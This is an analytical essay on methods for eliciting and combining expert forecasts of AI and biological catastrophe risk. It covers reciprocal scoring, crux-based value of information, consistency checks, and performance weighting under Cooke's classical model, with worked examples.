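The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk shows the same problem more clearly. The study, reported in July 2025, collected forecasts from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. Participants also estimated the risk if AI reached certain levels of ability. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the experts' median rose fivefold, to 1.5%, while the superforecasters'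 estimate roughly doubled.

Participants thought that models would reach that threshold on the virology test around 2030, but models had already crossed it in early 2025.

Taken at face value, the experts' conditional estimate was therefore already their estimate of the actual risk. Over five years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to 1.5%, and one of 1.5% to 7.3%. By the experts' own estimates, an official who read only the 0.3% figure would have underestimated the five-year risk nearly fivefold.

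But experts don't have to keep their conditional estimate when they learn that the condition has come true early. They may have assumed that by the time AI passed the virology test, it could also plan experiments and order materials, so a model that passes without those abilities would worry them less. Doing well on a test also differs from helping an attacker in a laboratory, and the two groups in SaferAI's pilot made a similar argument about hacking exercises.

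The institute could find out by telling the same experts that models have passed the test and asking them for the yearly risk again. If the median stays near 1.5%, the experts meant their original estimate and were wrong about when models would pass the test. If it falls back towards 0.3%, they had taken the test result as a sign of something larger, and the organisers should ask what that was and add it to the question.

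## Rewarding honest answers when the truth will come too late

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her expected score is lowest when q equals p, so she gains nothing by giving any other answer. But the organiser can't calculate the score without an outcome.

Rewards for accurate forecasts are weaker when the outcome is distant. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of ten questions about AI risk on a forecasting website, has an end date of 1 July 2100. At 5% interest, a $100 prize payable in 2100 is worth about $2.70 today, and most of the forecasters won't live to collect it. The problem is worse for questions about extinction, because nobody will be left to pay or be paid if it happens. A forecaster can be penalized only if humanity survives, and her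 penalty is then q², where q is the probability of extinction she reported, so she does best by reporting 0% whatever she believes.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, which doesn't require knowing the outcome.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, replaced the missing outcome with the forecasts of another skilled group:

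1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that have no contact.
2. Each forecaster studies the question, discusses it with her own team and predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organiser calculates both medians as soon as the forecasts are in.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer her number is to the other team's median.

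Suppose two teams of five estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and the organiser pays each person $100 minus the squared distance, in percentage points, between their answer and the other team's median. Team B answers 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so its median is 2%. Team A's members answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 12%, and earn $99, $100, $99, $64 and $0.

If a forecaster thinks the other team is skilled and will do its research, she should expect its median to be close to the best available estimate of the truth, so her own best estimate is also her best guess at the median. Like the Brier score, the payment rule in the example penalises very low answers too lightly, since an answer of 0.1% would still have earned over $96. Measuring distance in log-odds would penalise such answers properly.

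In the 2021 experiments, forecasters gave one number as both their own forecast and their prediction of the other group's forecast. An organiser can also ask for each forecaster's own estimate separately and see how far the two numbers differ.

### Two experiments

The first experiment tested whether reciprocal scoring reduces accuracy, using questions whose outcomes would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, New York's temperature and new COVID-19 cases in India. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that the five people closest to the real outcomes would win $100, and another that the five people closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts would win $100. The control group could win the same prizes by lottery. The table gives each group's median error for best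 guesses and for all the percentiles that people supplied. Errors are in control-group standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better.

| Group | People | Error, best guess | Error, whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
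| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring matched ordinary scoring on best guesses and did somewhat worse on ranges. Both beat the lottery. However, on seven of the ten questions, the median answer of the group scored on outcomes was closer to the superforecasters' median than that of the group paid to match the superforecasters, so the prize seems to have worked by making people try harder.

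The questions also made the method look good because they were resolved within a month and participants could consult public data, so any skilled panel's median would be near the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, adds that participants were predicting a group more skilled than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting their equals would.

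The second experiment used questions that can't be resolved. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated US deaths from COVID-19 as things stood, and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. They had two weeks and worked privately for the first four days. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives that year, over 40,000.

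The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. Their combined median was about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, which the count had passed by the end of September. Both teams had read the same kinds of epidemiological models and news, so they could easily have made the same errors.

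### Paying for opinion

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it pays people to guess other people's opinions. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) point out in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that paying people for matching one another draws out only what everybody already knows.

For example, suppose everyone has seen a published estimate of 5%, and a forecaster's private evidence points to 15%. She trusts the two equally, so she believes 10%. She expects the others' private evidence to point to 10% on average, and expects them to average that with the published 5%, so she predicts a median of 7.5%. But the others can reason the same way, so she should lower her prediction to 6.25%. If she keeps repeating this reasoning, she ends up reporting 5%, and the organiser never learns of her private evidence.

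Karger and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. The model assumes that forecasters share no prior estimate, so it leaves out the published 5%. If the forecaster in the example and the others all care equally about the truth and the prize, she reports 8.3%. If the prize matters four times as much as the truth, she reports 6.7%. Raising the prize makes forecasters work harder but also pulls their answers towards the published 5%.

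Seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey after the COVID-19 experiment said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%. Some thought the other team was biased, and some thought they knew something it didn't. To address the second problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with the results of an AI laboratory's unreleased model, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. A laboratory employee on the panel would have a financial incentive to leave those results out of their forecast, because the other team probably wouldn't know them.

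Srinivasan and colleagues propose a different design, in which forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. The organiser pays forecasters for how much they moved the estimate towards the final forecast, and gives the last few a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen the most evidence, so her forecast is the best available substitute for the truth. The proof that honesty is in forecasters' interest assumes that they share a prior and hold independent pieces of evidence, but AI experts who read the same papers don't have independent evidence.

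Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that proofs that a scoring method rewards honesty usually assume people value each extra point of score equally. A contest with five winners breaks that assumption, because a forecaster in the middle of the field loses nothing by gambling on an unusual answer. Scoring against real outcomes can also reward luck in a contest, so *WOMAC* (2025) scores competitors against an estimate of the truth built from the experts' predictions.

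Some questions allow a chain of payments that ends in a real outcome. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal for getting good predictions from AI systems, scores each forecast against the next one and the last against the truth. A human panel could do the same for cybercrime losses in 2031, with the forecast made in 2028 determining the payments for the one made in 2027. Redwood Research considers the real outcome essential, because without it the forecasts could be arbitrary as long as they agreed. The method therefore doesn't work for questions about extinction, which can't provide an outcome to score against.

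### When the teams read the question differently

Reciprocal scoring works badly on ill-defined questions. Suppose team A takes "doom" to mean extinction and puts it at 1%, while team B takes it to mean any permanent loss of control and puts it at 20%. If each team knows the other's definition, A's members earn most by answering 20% and B's by answering 1%. If a member of A thinks B is equally likely to use either definition, squared-distance payments reward an answer of 10.5%, which answers neither version of the question.

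With practice, the teams would probably settle on the interpretation of the question they think is most popular. Their medians would then agree because they had guessed the same meaning, and the organiser could mistake this for agreement about the risk. The method needs a clearer question than an ordinary survey does. Before anyone predicts the other team, each forecaster should write down what she takes the question to mean, and the organiser should compare these interpretations across teams.

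### Cruxes and the value of information

Organisers can also look for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers should change the long-run estimate. For a long-run outcome U and a crux C, Bayes's rule gives:

P(U | C) = P(C | U) × P(U) / P(C)

Take a worried expert who puts an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%. The crux is whether researchers will find a convincing way to check an AI's goals by 2030. She gives that a 25% chance in futures without a catastrophe and 5% in futures with one:

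1. The chance of the breakthrough is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 20%.
2. If it happens, her estimate falls to 0.05 × 0.25 / 0.20 = 6.25%.
3. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 0.95 × 0.25 / 0.80 = 29.7%.

The fall of 18.75 points has a 20% chance and the rise of 4.7 points has an 80% chance, so the expected change is zero. This always holds, because someone who expects future evidence to make her more worried on average should already be more worried. The expected size of the change, ignoring its direction, is 7.5 points.

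Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use almost exactly these probabilities to illustrate a good crux. They measure a crux by its value of information, the expected reduction in uncertainty, where uncertainty about a probability p is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expert's uncertainty is 0.562 now and would average 0.533 once she knew whether the breakthrough had happened. Resolving the crux would remove about 5% of her uncertainty, and learning the outcome itself would remove all of it. Measuring the reduction as a share of a person's uncertainty makes cruxes comparable between people. A sceptic at 1% whose estimate would go to 3.37% or 0.41% expects to move by less than one percentage point, but resolving her crux would remove nearly 10% of her uncertainty.

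To find such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would most change the interviewee's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions that can be resolved. Eight superforecasters then rated the best ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

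The highest-rated 2030 question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, elections, homes or jobs. Its answer would remove 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, although one strong opinion raised that figure. The outcome of a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029 would remove 0.3%. There were only eight raters, so the ranking could easily change in another sample.

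An organiser can score a forecaster's 20% for the breakthrough in 2030, but not the 6.25% and 29.7% that depend on it. A forecaster faces no penalty if she promises to change her mind and then doesn't, or if she finds a reason why this breakthrough doesn't count. Organisers should therefore record the promised updates and ask again when the crux resolves. Cruxes also overlap. If two events would each triple someone's odds but tend to happen together, seeing both should raise her odds by much less than a factor of nine. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't measure these overlaps in its project with sceptics and worried experts, so its results don't show how either group would react to several results at once in 2030.

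### Conditional questions and causes

Organisers can't score a conditional forecast, such as an estimate of the risk if AI progress is rapid, unless the scenario happens. The difference between two conditional forecasts also doesn't measure the scenario's effect.

Suppose governments might pause AI development. There is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case a pause has a 60% chance because of early accidents. If AI is mostly safe, a pause has a 5% chance. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe either way:

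| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous (20%) | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| AI is mostly safe (80%) | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

A correct forecaster gives a 7.6% risk of catastrophe if there is a pause and 2.8% if there isn't. The pause seems to nearly triple the risk because it mostly happens in scenarios where AI is dangerous.

Karger and colleagues avoided this problem when they asked about mask mandates, which are more likely when many people are dying. They asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed. In the example, an immediate pause gives a risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%, and ruling out a pause gives 4.8%, so the forecaster correctly reports that the pause halves the risk. The organiser should ask for both figures, because the ordinary forecast of 3.6% already includes the chance of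 a later pause. Comparing 2.4% with 3.6% would show only half the benefit.

People may also be bad at conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues found little evidence on how accurate such forecasts are or how best to ask for them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect, which they can't do with a pause on AI.

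### Checks that need no truth

Some errors are visible without any outcome, because the answers contradict one another. An organiser can check each expert's answers against four rules:

- **Totals.** The probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case add up to 100%.
- **Periods and severity.** A risk by 2050 is at least as high as the same risk by 2030, and extinction is no likelier than a catastrophe that includes it.
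- **Combinations.** P(U) is at least P(C) × P(U | C).
- **Wording.** "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050" and "AI will not cause a catastrophe by 2050" get probabilities that add up to 100%, even weeks apart.

Experienced forecasters break these rules too. In the *Conditional Trees* study, superforecasters' first conditional answers often broke the third rule, so the survey software flagged those answers and asked for a revision.

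An expert's answers vary even when the question doesn't change, so the wording check must also repeat some questions word for word. If rewording changes the answers more than repetition does, the experts may be reading the two versions differently or may have no settled belief to report.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, since someone who puts every catastrophe at 0% passes every consistency check. Fixing a contradiction doesn't necessarily improve the estimate either. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, a crux at 20%, and extinction given the crux at 10%. The last two imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, so she could raise her 1% to 2%, lower the chance of the crux to 10%, or lower the conditional risk to 5%. The organiser should ask which of the three numbers she trusts least and why, because a forecaster who just wants the warning to disappear will change whichever is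 easiest.

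## Combining experts and weighting them by performance

After checking the experts' answers for contradictions, an organiser still has one number per expert, and most readers want a single figure. She can treat the experts equally and choose a way of averaging, or she can test them on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, as Roger Cooke's classical model does.

### Treating the experts equally

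Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The table shows the results of three simple rules for combining these estimates, and how each result changes when one expert revises her answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Average through odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 8.8% | 3% | 1.7% |
| Middle answer rises from 3% to 8% | 9.8% | 8% | 3.2% |
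| Highest answer rises from 30% to 60% | 14.8% | 3% | 3.4% |

As in the earlier example with two experts, if the expert with the lowest estimate lowers it further, the mean hardly changes but the average through odds falls a lot. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, which protects it from typing errors and misreadings, but it can jump when one expert in the middle changes her estimate.

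Each average suits a different view of why the experts disagree. If exactly one of the five understands AI correctly and nobody can tell which, the mean of 8.8% is the right probability. If all five have seen the same evidence and their log-odds scatter at random around a good estimate, averaging the log-odds cancels the scatter. The median is a sensible choice when some answers may be mistakes. An organiser rarely knows which view is right, so she should publish the five answers along with the average.

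None of these rules uses information about who is good at estimating. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes research on a survey in which professional economists have forecast inflation, output and unemployment since 1968. The ten forecasters who had done best over the previous five quarters were more accurate, on average, than the whole crowd, and accuracy fell as the researchers added more forecasters. Those economists forecast the same quantities every quarter and soon learned the results. Experts on AI catastrophe have no such record, so an organiser has to create one with seed questions.

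### How the classical model scores an expert

For each seed question and each question of interest, the expert gives her 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. These are the values that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of lying below.

The three percentiles cut the scale into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organiser counts where the answers to N seed questions fell, converts the counts to shares s, and calculates how far the shares are from the probabilities:

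I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score, which recent papers call statistical accuracy, is then:

calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I

This is a p-value. It approximates the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

| Seeds | Answers in each interval | 2N × I | Calibration score |
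|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |

An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes a scale that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, with a margin of 10% at each end. If wᵢ is the share of that scale taken up by interval i, then:

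information = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/wᵢ)

On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentiles are at 10, 30 and 50 scores 0.58. An expert whose percentiles are at 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, so halving the range doubles the score here. An expert's information score is the average over the seed questions.

Her weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, as long as her calibration reaches a cut-off. Here are three experts who answered 20 seeds:

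| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.16 | 0.0002 | 0% |
| B | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 45% |
| C | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.72 | 55% |

Expert A's narrow ranges don't earn her a high weight, because half the true values fell outside them. Cooke and Goossens (2008) explain in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that the information score changes slowly and the calibration score very fast, so calibration largely determines the weights. Information matters mainly when comparing experts with similar calibration, such as B and C.

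To set the cut-off, the software drops the worst-calibrated expert, then the next worst, and so on. It keeps the set of experts whose combined distribution scores best on the seed questions. It can't drop an expert and keep a worse-calibrated one, even if that would raise the score. In a Dutch study of office rents, combining the best-calibrated portfolio manager with the third-best would have scored higher than using the best one alone, but the rule doesn't allow skipping the second-best. Cooke and Goossens accept this drawback because, without the rule, weights would look haphazard and experts could try to influence them.

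Finally, the model takes a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier, but it hides disagreement, as with the two distant ranges in the IDEA section, and can distort the middle of the distribution. In an example from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

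### What ten seeds can and can't show

Most panels use about ten seed questions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, calls this a compromise that allows only coarse distinctions. With ten seeds, an average of 0.5 true answers should fall in each of a calibrated expert's outer intervals. A common rule for this kind of test requires an average of five, which would take 100 seeds.

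An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 missed with four of her ten 90% ranges, but her calibration score is 0.10, well above the usual 0.05 cutoff for rejecting a hypothesis. Another expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores about eight times as high. Luck can easily produce such a gap. With many seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts take the same test, there is a 50% chance that one scores at least twice as high as the other, even though they are equally well calibrated.

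Many experts are badly overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 320 experts on 33 professional panels. Only 87 had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Ten seed questions are enough to identify that third, but not to rank the good experts.

Colson and Cooke also review two easier substitutes for seed questions. Experts' ratings of one another correlate with years of experience and publications but not with performance, and weights based on citations can produce badly calibrated combinations.

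### Evidence from old seeds and new ones

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. They scored each panel's combined distribution as if it came from one expert, multiplying its calibration score by its information score. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on 44 panels. On 15 panels, one expert received all the performance weight.

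*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes this comparison for evaluating the weights with the same formula and the same seed questions that had produced them. An expert who did well on those questions by luck gets a high weight, and the same lucky answers then make that weight look justified.

A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the result on others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights on 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well about 21% of the time.

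In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) answered with a different test, splitting the seed questions of 13 panels in half and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more out of 26. The probability of 20 or more is 0.5%.

Cooke also argued that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example of a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails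 falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The model is then tested on the missing tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. This biases the test against the model, but it also shows how much one seed can change the weights.

Colson and Cooke tested performance weights by setting them on 80% of each panel's seeds and scoring them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights on 26 of 33 panels. Their typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 on the seeds used to set the weights to 1.4 on held-out seeds. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights did better on 42. Performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights on held-out seeds, scoring 0.43 on average against 0.54, but their narrower ranges more than offset this in the combined score.

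That trade is hard to judge, because a panel with ten seeds leaves only two for the test, and two seeds can hardly detect overconfidence. Suppose an expert's honest 90% range is 25 to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100, but she reports 34 to 66 as her 90% range. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, the narrower range contains the truth only about 70% of the time. Her information score doubles from 0.37 to 0.74, but her average calibration score on two seeds falls only from 0.56 to 0.40. The product of the two scores rises by about 40%, so the overconfident range scores better. Colson and Cooke found an advantage of about the same size for performance weights. Some of that advantage may therefore come from rewarding narrow ranges, although the test can't show how much.

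Comparisons of medians avoid this problem. In an earlier study, which Colson and Cooke summarise, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every split of the seed questions from 62 panels. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions overlap heavily, so the evidence amounts to 62 panels rather than millions of independent tests.

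Performance weighting improves medians only modestly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared three ways of getting a single number from a panel, apparently testing them on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of their equally weighted distributions cut the typical error by 32%, and doing the same with performance weights cut it by 39%. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, which requires no seed questions.

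The same paper tests whether skill or only luck explains why some experts performed better than others. The researchers shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were only luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. On 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least across the seed questions on one panel.

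### Objections to weighting

Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to be honest on every question. Cooke's proof that experts do best by being honest applies to average shares over a long list of questions, so they could still gain by being dishonest on individual ones.

For example, an expert who knows only the plausible range of each answer could get a perfect calibration score on 20 questions. On nine questions she puts her 5th percentile and her median together near the bottom of the scale and her 95th percentile at the top, so the truth almost certainly falls between the median and the 95th percentile. On nine others she does the reverse. On the last two she gives one range that is certainly too high and one that is certainly too low. Her counts across the four intervals are then 1, 9, 9 and 1, which is perfect calibration. Her information score on the first 18 questions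 can reach about 1.4, because she puts 45% of the probability in a tiny part of the scale. Anyone who reads her answers will notice this, so the organiser should read them before calculating weights, but experts who want to influence AI policy have a motive to try something subtler.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that weighting experts unequally brings much benefit, because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objects that they did not consider the large public record of expert panels. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, insist in their subtitle that "only experimental evidence" can settle the matter.

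The public record shows that experts' performance on some seed questions predicts their performance on others from the same list. It rarely shows whether seeds predict performance on the panel's target questions, because organisers usually consult experts when nobody can observe the answers. The office rents study was an exception. Its seeds were rent indices for large Dutch cities, and its targets were the rents of particular buildings, which the researchers could check a year later. Equal weighting gave medians slightly closer to the true values than performance weighting did, but its ranges were much worse calibrated. An experiment along Bolger and Rowe's lines could use many panels with targets that resolve within a year and let people who don't know the targets choose the seeds.

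The model and the Brier score also set different standards for a good expert. Cooke imagines two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. The first is perfectly calibrated, so when she says 15%, it rains on 15 of those 100 days. With the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.17 and the second's is 0.08, which is better. Cooke considers the second forecaster's numbers dangerous to act on.

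Anyone who noticed the pattern would prefer her, because her forecasts identify every rainy day. But noticing it takes a long record. A panel that forecasts AI incidents every month could build such a record and use it to correct its members' numbers. When a panel meets once to discuss catastrophes, readers have to take its numbers at face value, so Cooke's emphasis on calibration makes more sense.

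### The ice-sheet panel

Estimates of future sea level share some problems with estimates of AI risk, because the outcomes lie decades ahead and experts disagree about processes that nobody has observed at full scale. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and four colleagues, including Cooke, published a classical-model study of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level by dates as late as 2300 under two warming scenarios.

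Their combined distribution for 2°C of warming had a median contribution to sea level of 26 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. A sea wall planner needs the 5% figures more than the medians, and an average of best guesses wouldn't provide them.

The weights behind such results can depend heavily on which seeds are used. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi examined the panel's data, which covered 20 experts and 16 seeds. They calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Replacing three seeds could therefore give all the weight to a different expert. The researchers conclude that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

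Colson and Cooke tested 33 panels, including an earlier ice-sheet panel with ten experts and 11 seeds. When all the seeds were used to set the weights, performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert and scored about 2.5 times as high as equal weighting on those same seeds. On held-out seeds, it scored 12% lower than equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice when this happens, and Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to them as long as the result is acceptably calibrated. An organiser can routinely calculate both weightings and compare them on held-out seeds.

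### Seeds for AI

A limited search found no elicitation of AI risk that used Cooke's classical model with real seed questions. The closest match, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), treats language models as the experts and uses seed questions to decide how far to trust each one on each subject. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they weren't best on every measure. They helped most when some language models were unreliable. The ransomware panel in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had no seed questions. The researchers instead compared each expert with the group's mean, which measures agreement, not accuracy.

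Good seed questions resemble the target questions and have answers that experts can't look up. Colson and Cooke advise against general knowledge questions, because experts do no better on them than other people and scores on them don't predict experts' performance in their own field. They suggest drawing seed questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual breakdowns of published data.

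A study of the Great Lakes, in which nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species brought in by ships, is a good model for AI. The experts were scored on 13 seed questions about quantities for 2006, such as the weight of the commercial fish catch, that government agencies had not yet published. The target questions included the same quantities for 2025. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and two experts received all the weight.

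For AI, an organiser could use several kinds of seed:

| Seed question | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a newly tested AI agent on a set of hacking exercises | Knowledge of how fast abilities improve | Scores on different tests rise together |
| Number of AI incidents that a public database will record next quarter | Knowledge of how often harm happens | The count depends on reporting habits |
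| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI next year, by type of crime | Knowledge of costs | AI's share of the losses is unknown |
| Result of an unpublished uplift study | Knowledge of how much AI helps attackers | Few studies exist, and some are confidential |

Benchmarks would supply the most questions. Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated panels by hiding one AI agent's success rate and asking for an estimate based on the other agents' rates. Their three sets of hacking tests cover 10, 20 and 23 agents. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 percentage points, so the questions aren't trivial. Human experts could answer such questions too, if the organiser used unpublished results.

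The chi-square test assumes that an expert's answers are independent, which is a problem when the seeds are benchmark questions. Suppose an expert expects slow progress and answers 20 of them, and the true values fall in her four ranges, from lowest to highest, 0, 4, 10 and 6 times. Her calibration score is 0.0007, which would remove her from almost any panel. But the six values above her 95th percentile may all come from one mistake about the pace of AI. The model allows for this by replacing N with a smaller "effective" number of seeds. Cooke and Goossens did this in a study of Dutch dikes, counting 47 measurements as 10 when comparing it with other studies. If her 20 questions count as only 5 independent ones, her score is 0.23. The organiser has to choose the effective number by judgment, and in this case the choice determines whether her estimates are used.

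Seeds can also be fair questions that don't test relevant knowledge. A study of space debris used the number of fragments added to orbit each year from 1961 to 1986 as seeds. The experts assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied randomly, and nobody had relevant knowledge to apply. Monthly counts of AI incidents could have the same fault if they depend mainly on which stories journalists pick up.

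### From seeds to catastrophes

Skill on seed questions about AI should carry over best to similar quantities, such as next year's losses or the success rate of the next model. The argument that it extends to extinction is much weaker, partly because the questions differ in form. The classical model scores the percentiles that experts give for quantities, while a catastrophe has a single probability. An older version of the method has experts sort events into probability bins, but the lowest bin is usually 10%. Checking estimates of 1% would take more events than anyone could collect. If an expert rates 100 events at 1%, about one should happen, but even if the true rate were 3%, there would be a 42% chance that no more than two happened.

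The seeds may also fail to separate the people who disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, sceptics and worried experts both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. If a sceptic and a worried expert give the same ranges for benchmark scores and cybercrime losses, the seeds provide no evidence about which of them is right about catastrophe, however many the organiser uses. With only ten seeds, people whose ranges differ slightly could still get very different weights. The model gave one expert all the weight on a third of Cooke and Goossens' panels. If it did the same with the five experts who said 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, the panel's estimate would be one person's number, and luck on a few seeds could decide which person's.

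When seed questions do separate forecasters by accuracy, the weights depend on the subjects the organiser chooses. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts beat superforecasters on AI progress but did worse on climate technology, and across all the early questions neither group's accuracy was related to its long-run views. Seeds about AI benchmarks would have favoured the AI experts, who gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe, while seeds about hydrogen prices would have favoured the superforecasters. Benchmark seeds are more relevant, but they test beliefs about the speed of progress and reveal little about how well someone can judge whether people could control a very capable system.

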